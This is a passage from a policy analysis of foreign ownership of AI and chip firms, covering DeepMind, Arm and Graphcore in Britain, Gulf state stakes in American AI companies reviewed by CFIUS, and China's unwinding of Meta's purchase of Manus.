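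A veto in 2014 would probably have kept DeepMind British-owned, but smaller and slower. There is a reasonable chance that the company would have lost its best people or closed. It is less likely that it would have become an independent British frontier developer, but in that case Hogarth's veto would have been very valuable. Nobody can put firm odds on either outcome, because no European laboratory of that size stayed independent over the same years for comparison.

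Conditions on the sale of DeepMind might have served Britain better than a veto. Ministers could have approved it on terms that kept the headquarters in London and gave the ethics board legal force. But a five-year commitment, like the one SoftBank later gave for Arm, would have expired in 2019, seven years before the leadership moved.

The AI Now Institute rejects the premise of the debate, arguing that the wish to own a national champion has led British policymakers to judge success by frontier research alone and neglect whether AI helps the rest of the economy. This objection concerns what Britain should want from AI and does not settle whether a veto would have worked.

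### Why the NSI Act cannot reopen the sale

The NSI Act allows the government to call in deals completed on or after 12 November 2020. DeepMind's sale closed more than six years before that date, so ministers cannot use the Act to attach conditions to it or unwind it.

DeepMind's merger with Google Brain in 2023 came after the cut-off, but the Act applies to an internal reorganisation only if shares or assets change hands, and whether they did depends on how Google arranged the merger. Google announced the merger publicly, so the six-month window for calling it in has probably closed. Even a successful challenge would have affected only the reorganisation, not Google's ownership of DeepMind.

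The change of leadership in August 2026 falls outside the Act because Google appointed a different manager in a different city and nobody acquired anything. A transfer of model weights from a British subsidiary to an American one might count as the acquisition of an asset, but only if it gave the American company more use of the weights or more control over them than it already had.

Hogarth's other proposal, to buy DeepMind back, would need Google's agreement or a new Act of Parliament. The government now negotiates with Google for investment instead. According to Fortune (2025), Google committed £5 billion in 2025 to AI infrastructure and research in Britain and to modernising government computer systems. Later that year it agreed a science partnership with the government. These commitments depend on Google's continued interest in Britain.

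### SoftBank's purchase of Arm, 2016

Arm designs the basic architecture of processors and licenses it to other companies, which build it into their own chips. Almost every mobile phone uses an Arm design, as do many of the processors in AI data centres. Unlike DeepMind, Arm was already profitable and listed in London when SoftBank bid for it.

SoftBank's bid valued Arm at £24.4 billion, or £17 a share, 43 per cent above the previous closing price (Arm, 2016). SoftBank promised to double Arm's British workforce within five years and to increase its staff abroad. The same day, the business secretary called the bid a vote of confidence in the British economy and said that the government wanted the commitments on jobs and the Cambridge headquarters to be binding (Clark, 2016, *Statement on the proposed takeover of ARM Holdings*).

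The timing helps to explain the welcome. *Arm, the UK and Apple* points out that Britain had voted to leave the European Union less than four weeks earlier. The new prime minister, Theresa May, presented the bid as proof that the country could succeed outside the EU. Some of Arm's early engineers were less pleased. One of them, writing on a University of Manchester (2016) policy blog, compared the deal to selling the crown jewels.

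According to Fortune (2020), SoftBank avoided a formal review partly because its promise on jobs was legally binding. Arm grew to about 3,000 staff in Britain by August 2021 (Donaldson and Turner, 2021). The five-year promise shaped hiring until it expired the following month. In March 2022, no longer bound by it, Arm announced plans to cut 12 to 15 per cent of its workforce, mainly in Britain and the United States.

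### Nvidia's bid for Arm, 2020 to 2022

In September 2020 Nvidia, the American company whose chips train most AI models, agreed to buy Arm from SoftBank for $40 billion. This time the British government intervened, on two grounds that later accounts often conflate.

The competition case against the deal was that Nvidia would own designs its rivals depended on. It could have raised the price of Arm's licences, withheld the newest designs or learned about competitors' products before their release. AIwire reported that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had concluded that the deal would lessen competition. The American competition regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, sued to stop the purchase in December 2021.

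The security argument was less obvious, because Arm would pass from a Japanese owner to an American one and both countries are British allies. Hughes (2021) made the best case for it in *UK worries about national security in $40bn Softbank-Nvidia deal*, based much more on the danger of integration than on the buyer's nationality. SoftBank held Arm as an investment, whereas Nvidia would have made it an operating part of a larger company in the same industry. Once merged, the two would be hard to separate, and Arm's work might gradually move overseas.

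Peter Mandelson, a former business secretary, thought nationality was distorting the debate over Nvidia's bid for Arm. He said in City AM's *Lord Mandelson urges UK to block 'short-sighted' Arm takeover* that a Chinese bid would have caused alarm everywhere, but that the American bid would still give Nvidia great power over other companies' business.

Ministers sent the deal for an in-depth inquiry on both grounds in November 2021, using an older merger law because the NSI Act was not yet in force. The deal was the first to reach the second phase of a British national security review, according to fDi Intelligence. Nvidia and SoftBank abandoned it in February 2022, and the competition authority cancelled the inquiry.

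No British minister therefore blocked the deal, on security grounds or any other. The competition objections probably did more to end it than the security review, since regulators on both sides of the Atlantic shared them and the American regulator had already sued. That lawsuit alone might have ended the deal, though the security review added delay and uncertainty.

After the collapse, SoftBank still owned Arm. British ministers wanted SoftBank to list the company in London, but it chose New York, where technology shares sold for higher prices, and completed the listing in September 2023. By June 2026 Arm was worth about $370 billion, according to Koopman. SoftBank kept most of the shares.

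Nvidia came to dominate AI computing without owning Arm. Tom's Hardware attributes Nvidia's position to its own graphics processors and puts the company's market value at $4.5 trillion, many times its value when it bid for Arm. Nvidia kept licensing Arm's designs even after it sold its last Arm shares. The bid's failure kept Arm a neutral supplier to the whole industry but did little to spread AI computing power among more companies.

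### SoftBank's purchase of Graphcore, 2024

Graphcore, founded in Bristol in 2016, designed processors specifically for AI and hoped to compete with Nvidia. Investors put about $700 million into it and valued it at $2.8 billion in 2020. Sales remained low, and in 2022 Graphcore lost more than $200 million on revenue of $2.7 million and cut about a fifth of its staff. It left the Chinese market in 2023 because of American export controls.

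SoftBank bought Graphcore in July 2024 for an undisclosed price. Press reports put it at around $600 million, less than investors had put into the company. Computing hardware is one of the NSI Act's sensitive areas, so SoftBank had to notify the government before completing the purchase, and ministers let it proceed.

Graphcore kept its Bristol headquarters and most of its British engineers, and it began hiring again, but much of its planned growth is abroad. In October 2025 it announced an engineering campus in Bengaluru, India, with 500 planned jobs, about as many as the whole company had at the end of 2022.

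Blocking Graphcore's sale would have been riskier than blocking Arm's. Graphcore needed money, and no British buyer made a better offer. If ministers had refused SoftBank, Graphcore would probably have cut more jobs or closed, and Nvidia and other American chip companies could then have hired its engineers one at a time.

| | SoftBank and Arm, 2016 | Nvidia and Arm, 2020–22 | SoftBank and Graphcore, 2024 |
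|---|---|---|---|
| Government review | No formal review | Competition and national security | Notification under the NSI Act |
| Result | Completed, with a five-year promise on jobs | Abandoned before any decision | Completed |
| Ownership afterwards | SoftBank | SoftBank | SoftBank |
| Listing | Left London | New York from 2023 | None |
| Engineers | Cambridge headquarters, about 3,000 British staff by 2021 | No transfer to Nvidia | Bristol headquarters, new campus in India |
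| Likely result of a veto | Arm stays independent and listed in London | Much the same as what happened | Job cuts or closure |

### Peter Kyle's case for a veto

Peter Kyle, as business secretary, has indicated that he would have used the current law to block the foreign sale of a major British technology company, according to Why Media (2026). He almost certainly meant Arm, the company ministers cite most often when they complain that British technology firms grow abroad.

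Arm was a better candidate for a veto than DeepMind or Graphcore. The main danger of a veto is that the company fails for lack of money, and Arm faced little risk of this because it was profitable and could have carried on without a buyer. Blocking the sale to SoftBank would probably have kept Arm listed in London for some years, and British investors would have shared in the later rise in its value.

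The NSI Act protects national security and does not cover the loss of a stock market listing or future profits, so Kyle would have needed to show that SoftBank's ownership created a security risk. According to Freshfields, ministers have blocked or unwound deals under the Act only when the buyer was associated with China or Russia.

Buyers from allied countries do face scrutiny. American-linked buyers took part in 23 per cent of the deals called in for review during 2025–26, according to *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict* (2026), a commentary from RUSI, a London defence institute. When such deals posed risks, ministers usually imposed conditions. In 2025, for example, they required the buyer of Oxford Nanoscience to maintain manufacturing and supply from Britain. If the government reviewed SoftBank's bid today, it would more likely impose similar conditions than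 block the sale.

A veto probably would not have changed where Arm's engineers work, either. Arm kept its headquarters in Cambridge and enlarged its British workforce under SoftBank. An independent Arm might have grown there at a similar pace, or might have moved its listing to New York anyway, as other British companies have done without a takeover.

Kyle's other proposal deals more directly with the shortage of money that led DeepMind and Graphcore to sell. In June 2026 he said the government would take larger stakes in fast-growing British companies and accept more risk with public funds, as Koopman reports. The Bloomberg columnist also favours more domestic capital, but wants the government to use incentives to attract it from private investors. AI companies in London raised about $7 billion in 2025, almost twice the 2024 total. A frontier developer can spend more than that on computing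 power in a year, so a British company that reached the frontier would probably still need foreign money.

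## Gulf state money in American AI companies

American AI developers raise some of their money from government-controlled funds in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar. American officials have worried mainly that these investors' links to China could give Chinese companies a way to obtain American chips and AI models.

CFIUS made a Saudi fund sell its stake in the chip start-up Rain AI. It held up an Emirati company's investment in another chip company, Cerebras, for months before clearing it. By June 2026 Gulf investors also owned shares in the frontier developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI.

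### Rain AI: a forced sale

Rain AI, a Silicon Valley start-up, designs chips that imitate some workings of the brain and are meant to use less power by moving less data. OpenAI's co-founder Sam Altman was an early investor. In 2022 Prosperity7, a $1 billion venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, was a lead investor in a $25 million funding round for Rain. CFIUS later told Prosperity7 to undo the investment, according to Bloomberg News' *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023), which cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. The fund sold its shares to Grep VC, a Silicon Valley investment firm.

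CFIUS gave no public reason. Bloomberg News linked the case to growing American suspicion of Middle Eastern funds with ties to China, where Aramco had invested billions of dollars in energy. Prosperity7's role in the funding round may also have mattered, because lead investors in young companies often get a board seat or detailed information about the technology. Either would bring even a small stake within CFIUS's jurisdiction.

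The sale replaced one shareholder with another, and nothing in the Bloomberg account suggests that Rain's engineers or technology moved. Rain's technology was still at an early stage, and American venture capital could easily replace a share of $25 million. The order also did not stop Gulf money from reaching American chip design by other routes. In the month the sale became public, Bloomberg reported that Altman had been to the Middle East to raise money for a separate venture that would make AI chips to compete with Nvidia's.

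### Cerebras and G42: shares without votes

Cerebras, based in Sunnyvale, California, makes an AI chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, while other chipmakers cut each wafer into many smaller processors. Cerebras's largest customer was G42, an AI and cloud computing company in Abu Dhabi. G42 had bought about 1 per cent of Cerebras through an affiliate in 2021 for $40 million, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025). In 2024 G42 agreed to buy another $335 million of shares, which would have raised its holding to more than 5 per cent.

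G42 had worked closely with Huawei, a Chinese technology company that the United States has blacklisted. G42 cut those ties and signed a national security agreement with the US government in 2024 so that Microsoft could invest $1.5 billion in it, according to CP24's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as U.S. national security review drags on*, a Reuters story from March 2025. Some American politicians doubt that the break was complete. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* cites press reports that G42 moved its Chinese holdings to another investment firm, and that American intelligence officials linked technology from G42 to improvements in Chinese missiles.

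Cerebras and G42 voluntarily notified CFIUS of a sale of voting shares. They then changed the agreement to give G42 non-voting shares, NBC Miami reports, and argued that CFIUS no longer needed to review it. In September 2024 they asked to withdraw the notice. GovConWire reported that month that Cerebras was likely to postpone a stock market listing planned for mid-October. CFIUS was still considering the request in March 2025. The new Trump administration had not yet appointed the Treasury official who oversees CFIUS, and lawyers told Reuters that G42's past made approval politically risky for the remaining staff.

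On 31 March 2025 Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). That wording leaves it unclear whether CFIUS accepted the argument about non-voting shares or examined the stake and found the risk acceptable.

Clearance did not settle the matter for investors. Cerebras raised $1.1 billion later in 2025 and then withdrew its listing application. By December, as it prepared to apply again, it no longer listed G42 as an investor. Cerebras' *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026), dated 11 May, about 19 months after the original listing date, offered 30 million shares at an expected $150 to $160 each.

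### What removing the votes achieved

Voting rights matter mainly to CFIUS's test for whether an investor controls a company. CFIUS counts votes even if the investor promises not to use them, so G42 needed non-voting shares.

CFIUS may still review a holder of non-voting shares who can see chip designs or attend board meetings. Giving up votes was therefore not enough by itself to put G42's stake outside CFIUS's jurisdiction, and the companies' argument also depended on G42 having neither of these rights as a shareholder. That may have been hard to establish, because Cerebras was building AI data centres for G42 and could have shared technical details with it as a customer. Officials would have had to decide whether G42 received such information through its shares or through the separate supply contracts.

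### What a dominant customer can still influence

In 2023, G42 accounted for 83 per cent of Cerebras's $78.7 million in revenue. Cerebras lost $127.2 million that year, and without G42 its revenue would have been about $13 million.

A customer of that size can press for changes to a product, choose where the supplier installs its systems, or delay an order when the supplier is short of cash, all without voting rights. G42 also owned Condor Galaxy, a cloud service through which Cerebras sold computing time. CFIUS reviews investments, not ordinary supply contracts, so changing the type of share did not remove this influence. G42 also depended on Cerebras, because a company that has built data centres around one supplier's machines can't easily switch to another's.

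Cerebras grew quickly but did not become much less dependent on the UAE. Its revenue rose from $290.3 million in 2024 to $510 million in 2025, and it made a profit, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Systems Files Publicly for US IPO* (2026). Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* puts G42's share of the 2025 revenue at 24 per cent, but another 62 per cent came from a related customer, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. Together they bought about $440 million of products and services that year, more than the investment that CFIUS had spent months reviewing. The university also owed 78 per cent of Cerebras's unpaid customer bills at the end of the year, so late payment by that one customer could have caused serious trouble.

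Cerebras still expanded in Abu Dhabi after G42 exited as a shareholder. Semafor reported in December 2025 that Cerebras was adding staff in the UAE and planned to install up to 40 megawatts of computing power in Abu Dhabi. Cerebras kept its headquarters in California, but some of its growth went to the country where its main source of revenue was. It may now depend less on that revenue, because its final prospectus lists OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, among its customers.

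If CFIUS had blocked the $335 million purchase, Cerebras could probably have found the money elsewhere, since it raised more than three times as much in 2025. Finding another customer willing to provide most of its revenue would have been much harder.

### Stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI

The largest known Gulf position in frontier developers belongs to MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that G42 and the state investor Mubadala launched in 2024. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs both MGX and G42. MGX owns shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). The Qatar Investment Authority, a state fund, has invested in Anthropic and xAI. Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, has invested in xAI.

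| Developer | Gulf shareholders | Dates and amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | MGX, Qatar Investment Authority | MGX joined a $30 billion round in February 2026 and a $65 billion round in May 2026 |
| OpenAI | MGX | MGX was a shareholder by June 2026 |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Humain, MGX, Qatar Investment Authority, Kingdom Holding, Oman Investment Authority | The Qatari, Omani and Kingdom Holding investments date from December 2024; Humain put in $3 billion in February 2026 |

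MGX co-led Anthropic's February funding round, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Shortly before, it had been in talks to provide "hundreds of millions of dollars", Bloomberg Law's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic's $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reports. Anthropic's February valuation was roughly a third of the $965 billion at which investors valued it in May, so even $900 million in February would have bought less than 0.3 per cent of the company. MGX added to its stake in May, but The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026), which is very critical of the deal, also concludes that the stake is probably small and the UAE's influence limited.

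*The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain described itself as a "significant" minority shareholder in xAI. Humain had invested $3 billion in xAI's $20 billion funding round, or 15 per cent of the total. xAI merged with SpaceX soon afterwards, and Humain's holding became shares in a much larger company. Even if those shares had tripled in value, they would have been worth only about 0.5 per cent of the $1.77 trillion valuation expected for SpaceX's June 2026 listing.

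The contracts that set out these investors' rights are private. A shareholder with less than 1 per cent has little voting power, but a contract could still give it access to information or the right to join later funding rounds. A co-lead investor is more likely to get these terms than one that only contributes money.

CFIUS keeps its reviews confidential, so it is also unclear whether it reviewed these stakes. Unnamed sources revealed the Rain case, and Cerebras disclosed its own review when it applied to list its shares. SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic all planned to list in 2026, so their prospectuses might reveal similar reviews. Some of the investments may have carried too few rights to need a review.

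### Anthropic's refusal and change of mind

Anthropic at first ruled out money from the Gulf on moral and national security grounds. This policy was voluntary and stricter than CFIUS's rules, which allow passive investment. Anthropic dropped it as its need for capital grew. By mid-2026 the company was spending at least $1.25 billion a month on computing power, according to Semafor. Anthropic said it would use the money from the May round, including MGX's contribution, to expand its computing capacity.

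Critics say this money conflicts with Anthropic's argument, made in May 2026, that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI. The Intercept points out that the UAE bans political parties and punishes dissent. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told the publication that the investment made Anthropic's argument look more like a cynical policy position than a sincere one.

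The criticism is fair as a matter of consistency, but it has little bearing on who controls Anthropic. The UAE can profit from Anthropic's growth without any say over its models. The greater risk is that Anthropic comes to rely on Gulf investors in each new funding round and avoids decisions that might offend them. In February 2026 the pressure to avoid such decisions was probably weak, because a few hundred million dollars was at most about 3 per cent of the money raised. The 15 per cent of xAI's funding round that Humain provided would have been harder to replace at short notice.

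### One fund with shares in three rivals

MGX has stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, so it has less reason than an investor in only one of them to care which succeeds. Competition economists worry that shareholders with large stakes in several rivals may prefer them to compete less fiercely. MGX's known holding in Anthropic is far too small for it to impose such a preference on the company.

A more realistic concern is that a fund that invests in three developers may learn about each one's finances and spending plans before the public does. CFIUS's rules on minority stakes focus on technical information and do not treat access to ordinary financial results as a reason for review. If the developers listed their shares, this advantage would shrink, because they would have to disclose much of the same information to everyone.

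The same officials and companies also deal with developers in other roles. Sheikh Tahnoon oversees both MGX's investments and national security policy, and G42 is building a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI. The Intercept examined internet records and found that G42 and MGX had set up their systems to let staff use Anthropic's tools. Any of these relationships could give the UAE more knowledge of a developer or influence over it than owning a fraction of 1 per cent of its shares.

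MGX owns part of three frontier developers but is not known to control any of them, so by the simplest test of concentration, it has changed little. Shared ownership could still affect safety agreements between developers.

### The America First Investment Policy

Prosperity7 lost its stake in Rain under President Biden, and most of the known Gulf investments in frontier developers came after President Trump returned to office. Trump's memorandum of 21 February 2025, The White House's *America First Investment Policy* (2025), set out a more welcoming approach to allied investors. It directs officials to ease restrictions on foreign investors in proportion to their "verifiable distance and independence" from China and other adversaries. It also promises investors from allied and partner countries a faster process and describes their sovereign wealth funds favorably.

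The policy welcomes passive investment from every country, such as non-controlling stakes without votes, board seats, influence over management or access to non-public technology. G42's revised agreement with Cerebras, which predates the memorandum, fits that description at least on voting rights. The memorandum showed companies which kinds of deal the administration would favour, but it did not change the law that defines CFIUS's powers.

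Trump also wanted security agreements to require specific actions that companies could finish within a set time, rather than open-ended obligations. Cutting ties with Huawei is an action G42 could finish and officials could verify. Ensuring that G42 did not later rebuild those ties through another company would take continuous monitoring, which is the kind of obligation the policy tries to reduce.

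### A faster track for known investors

The Treasury announced the Known Investor Program in May 2025 to carry out the promise of faster reviews. Investors supply detailed information about themselves before they have a deal to file, so that CFIUS can work more quickly once they do. CFIUS began with a pilot for a sample of frequent filers from different countries. It has said the programme will not change its jurisdiction or the legal process for reviewing a deal. *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported in September that the full programme should start in 2027.

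In February 2026 the Treasury published proposed rules for who could join the CFIUS Known Investor Program. Eligibility would depend on an investor's record with CFIUS and its ties to adversary countries or sanctioned parties, not on a list of approved countries, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). Milbank's *CFIUS Proposes Known Investor Program* (2026) says an investor would need to have made at least three filings in the previous three years, expect to make another within a year, and have a clean compliance record.

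These rules would do little for a fund that buys only small passive stakes, since it may never need to file, but they would help one that also buys data centres, chip companies or larger holdings. The UAE had long lobbied for a faster process, according to Senate Banking Democrats, and its officials welcomed the pilot.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told the Treasury that the proposed rules had gaps (FDD 2026). It argued that Chinese investors often hide behind holding companies, minority vehicles and venture funds, so a programme that checks only an investor's declared owners could miss them. The objection also applies to Gulf funds, because some have invested in Chinese companies or alongside them. Advance questionnaires could help officials trace such links, but only if investors answer fully and officials keep checking after investors join the programme.

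### Did screening keep control in American hands?

The case that screening worked is that it limited Gulf investors' ownership and control of American AI companies. Prosperity7 lost its stake in Rain, and G42 agreed to give up votes in Cerebras and later dropped off the company's list of investors. No Gulf fund is known to control Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI. G42 also cut its ties with Huawei to work with American companies, which a ban on its investments might not have achieved. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a think tank that studies relations between the United States and Europe, notes that American law can bar a company from sharing controlled technology with foreign owners even after officials approve their investment.

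Screening only partly explains the Gulf funds' limited influence over Anthropic and OpenAI. By 2026 both companies were already so valuable that few investors could have bought control, and their founders had strong reasons to give new shareholders as few rights as possible. Without CFIUS, the Gulf funds might have obtained more information or a few board seats, but probably not control.

Rostoum is more worried than reassured. She argues that ownership of AI companies now matters for military power, because armed forces use the companies' models, and that layers of funds can hide who ultimately owns a company. The Cerebras case shows another weakness in screening based on share ownership, because the company's Emirati customers kept their influence whether or not G42 owned shares.

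Senate Democrats make the more serious charge that Emirati money may have influenced the officials who decide these cases. They cite reporting that a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, four days before the 2025 inauguration. They also list ten government decisions that benefited the UAE, including the Cerebras clearance and the Known Investor pilot, and raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme.

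Their report comes from one party and shows that the decisions followed the payment, but doesn't establish that the payment caused them. The Cerebras decision is weak evidence for the charge, because the Reuters account in CP24 describes approval as likely in late 2024, while Biden was still president. The conflict of interest is still a problem for any system that relies on confidential decisions, since outsiders can't check the reasons for a clearance.

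### Where the data centres went

The larger shift towards the Gulf has been in computing power. MGX joined a group that agreed in October 2025 to buy the American company Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion, according to The National (2026). Aligned's existing American sites stay where they are, and CFIUS can review the deal if MGX gets enough rights.

New data centres in Abu Dhabi are outside CFIUS's jurisdiction. G42 is developing a campus there with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Hancock puts its planned capacity at up to 5 gigawatts and its cost at about $30 billion. Stargate UAE, one part of the campus, has a planned capacity of 1 gigawatt, with the first 200 megawatts due by the end of 2026. Nvidia chips began arriving in May 2026.

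The American government controlled this project through chip exports. The Trump administration ended Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped the number of advanced chips the UAE could import. In May 2025 it also reached a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, and in November it authorised the sale of 35,000 to G42. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) describes Trump's approach as more transactional than Biden's and as an attempt to secure the Gulf market for American companies.

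Supporters argue that the UAE can build faster than the United States and so gives American developers extra capacity. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute calls the Gulf an "external accelerator" for the American industry. The arrangement also gives the UAE leverage that a small shareholder lacks. A government can cut the electricity, change the law or seize a building on its own territory, and a developer that has moved important work there would need time to move it back. How much this matters depends on what share of a developer's computing power is in the country and whether the developer could replace it.

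### Did the money keep frontier development in the United States?

The seven largest Gulf state funds invested $70 billion in the United States in 2025, more than twice the 2024 figure, according to *Gulf sovereign funds ramp up US bets* (Martin, 2026). That total is a poor measure of support for frontier AI because it includes $29 billion for the video game company Electronic Arts, and MGX is not one of the seven funds. Diego Lopez, whose consultancy GlobalSWF compiled the figures, said it was unclear how much of the increase was due to Trump's policies and how much to the funds simply following good opportunities.

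MGX's February contribution to Anthropic was useful but small. At $1.25 billion a month, even $900 million would have paid for only about three weeks of computing power. Without it, Anthropic would probably have raised slightly less or sold more shares to someone else. xAI relied more on Gulf money, and without Humain's $3 billion it might have had to build more slowly or accept a lower valuation. Neither company would likely have left the United States for lack of this money, since most of its investors would still have been there.

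A ban on Gulf investment might instead have pushed the funds to support developers in other countries. The White House wants allied capital to help ensure that AI companies grow in the United States, and some of the money that went into xAI and Anthropic might otherwise have paid for a rival. Yet the Gulf states bought shares in American companies while also spending heavily on their own AI industries. The UAE wants AI to provide 40 per cent of its economic output by 2031, and Saudi Arabia is aiming for 12 per cent by the end of the decade.

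Gulf state investment did not move the main American developers or their staff, but the accompanying chip deals added computing power in Abu Dhabi. If OpenAI runs its models on the campus there, it will have to store copies of their weights on site or connect the machines to copies elsewhere. CFIUS could not review a transfer of weights to the campus because it would involve no investment in an American business, and export law no longer has a general licence requirement for model weights.

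## Meta's purchase of Manus and China's order to undo it

In April 2026 Chinese officials ordered Meta, the owner of Facebook, to give up Manus, an AI company it had bought four months earlier for about $2 billion. Manus makes AI agents, programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks such as researching a market or building a website. The officials worried that an American buyer was taking technology developed in China, while American officials had worried that technology might flow the other way, to China through Gulf investors.

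Manus had moved its headquarters from China to Singapore before the sale, but Chinese officials reviewed the deal and ordered it undone. Meta complied, and by September Manus was independent again, owned largely by its founders and Chinese investors. Most of its staff had been working outside China since 2025, and there is little sign that they have returned.

### From Beijing to Singapore

Xiao Hong founded Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology in April 2022. A Chinese disputes lawyer, writing for the legal publisher Chambers, cites press reports that the company's engineers developed the early version of Manus and that Xiao still owned 28 per cent of the company in early 2025. *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the company's first product as a browser extension that gave users several AI models through one interface.

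In 2023 the founders added foreign companies to the group. According to *Steering the Ship*, an account of the case by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, a Hong Kong company owned a second Beijing company, which did the research and ran the product. A separate Singapore company handled overseas business.

Manus released its agent by invitation in March 2025. The Chinese business outlet 雷达财经 reported in *Manus恢复“单身”身价再涨，但战场已“大变天”* (2026) that invitation codes sold for as much as 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. In April the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company. American officials later questioned the investment.

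Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore that summer and stopped serving users in China. Accounts differ on what happened to its Chinese staff. Chambers cites reports that most of them moved to Singapore, while Zhong Lun writes that the company gradually dissolved its team in China. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) says the core employees moved and Manus dismantled its Chinese operations. The most important engineers probably moved, and many of the others probably lost their jobs. By December 2025 Manus had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

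Zhong Lun reports that people call this kind of move "Singapore washing". It can help a Chinese start-up raise foreign money and escape some of the restrictions that China and the United States place on technology companies. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) reports that contracts with American funds commonly require Chinese founders to move key staff abroad, close their operations in China and block Chinese users.

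Morgan Lewis also writes that Manus dissolved its original Chinese company, but this seems wrong. Zhong Lun says the Chinese companies still exist, and in October 2026 雷达财经 found Beijing Butterfly Effect in a Chinese company database with Xiao as its legal representative. Officials in Beijing can still regulate a surviving Chinese company, even if its engineers have left.

### Four months from purchase to order

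Manus announced on 29 December 2025 that it was joining Meta. Neither company disclosed the price, which press reports put at $2 billion to $3 billion. Meta said that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would end its services and operations in China, according to Associated Press' *Meta claims 'no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI'* (2025). Xiao was to become a Meta vice-president. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta planned to bring the team of about 100 into its wider AI organisation, while Manus said it would continue to operate from Singapore.

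O'Melveny dates the completion of Meta's purchase to December 2025, and Manus later told users that Meta had acquired it on the day of the announcement, although some legal commentary calls the purchase "proposed". Chinese officials therefore had to undo a completed takeover.

On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would assess whether the deal complied with rules on technology exports, data transfers, outbound investment and cross-border mergers. The companies kept working together in the meantime. On 18 March Manus released tools that connected its agent to Instagram and Meta's advertising system, according to Manus's list of product announcements.

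In late March the Wall Street Journal reported that two Manus executives could not leave China. *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026), a notice from Singapore's NTU, identifies them as co-founders. Chambers points out that the newspaper described official guidance to stay in the country for the time being, with no formal ban, though many accounts call it an exit ban. The commerce ministry said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter. For a founder with family or property in China, informal advice from officials may be as effective as a ban.

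The NDRC's security review office issued its order on 27 April. It was the first time China had used its 2021 Measures to undo a completed deal, according to O'Melveny. The companies could not appeal, because Chinese law makes security review decisions final.

### The legal reasoning behind a one-sentence order

The order is a single sentence that prohibits the foreign acquisition and requires the parties to undo it. It gives no reasons and doesn't name Meta. The office that issued it shows that officials used the security review law, but lawyers have had to infer the rest of the reasoning.

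Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* translates the order as a block on the foreign acquisition of "the Manus project". Legal commentaries from Chambers and O'Melveny suggest that officials chose "project" to cover the whole business, whichever company owned it. But *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), an English report from the state news agency Xinhua, refers to "the Manus acquisition project", where "project" means the deal itself. The Chinese phrase allows both readings, so the word is weak evidence of what officials thought they were regulating.

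The main legal difficulty with China's order is that an American company bought a Singaporean one, while China's foreign investment law covers investment within China. The law includes investment made "directly or indirectly", and lawyers have proposed two ways to connect the sale to China through that wording.

Chambers argues that Manus remained one continuous business with Chinese origins, because engineers in China began the research and the same product, technology and core team then moved to Singapore. On this view, Meta's purchase of the Singapore company was an indirect foreign investment in that business. The purchase gave Meta control of a business in a sensitive sector, so officials could review it.

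Manus moved its algorithms, data and know-how out of China without registering an outbound investment, obtaining a technology export licence or passing a data export assessment. Zhong Lun therefore concludes that these assets still belonged to a Chinese enterprise when Meta gained control of them. The firm adds that the earlier move to Singapore did not itself require a security review, because Manus still had a Chinese controller then.

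Zhong Lun's version does identify something Chinese that Meta acquired, but it holds only if Manus needed those approvals. Chambers and Morgan Lewis both find that China's list of controlled technologies does not clearly cover AI agents, which weakens the claim that Manus needed export licences. The requirements on data and outbound investment might still have applied. The commerce ministry said it would look into such questions, but no Chinese authority has publicly found that Manus broke these rules.

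Chambers' version does not depend on any breach, but its boundary is blurred, as Chambers concedes. If a company wrote its first prototype in Beijing and has done everything since in Singapore, it is hard to say how many years of work abroad would end China's claim.

The United States has also intervened in a completed deal involving companies registered elsewhere. In 2020, after a CFIUS review, it ordered ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to sell TikTok's American business, which had grown partly out of ByteDance's 2017 purchase of the American app Musical.ly. Chambers notes that the American claim was easier to justify than China's because ByteDance had bought an American business that still had American users and operations. Manus had no service in China when Meta bought it.

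### Why officials used security review

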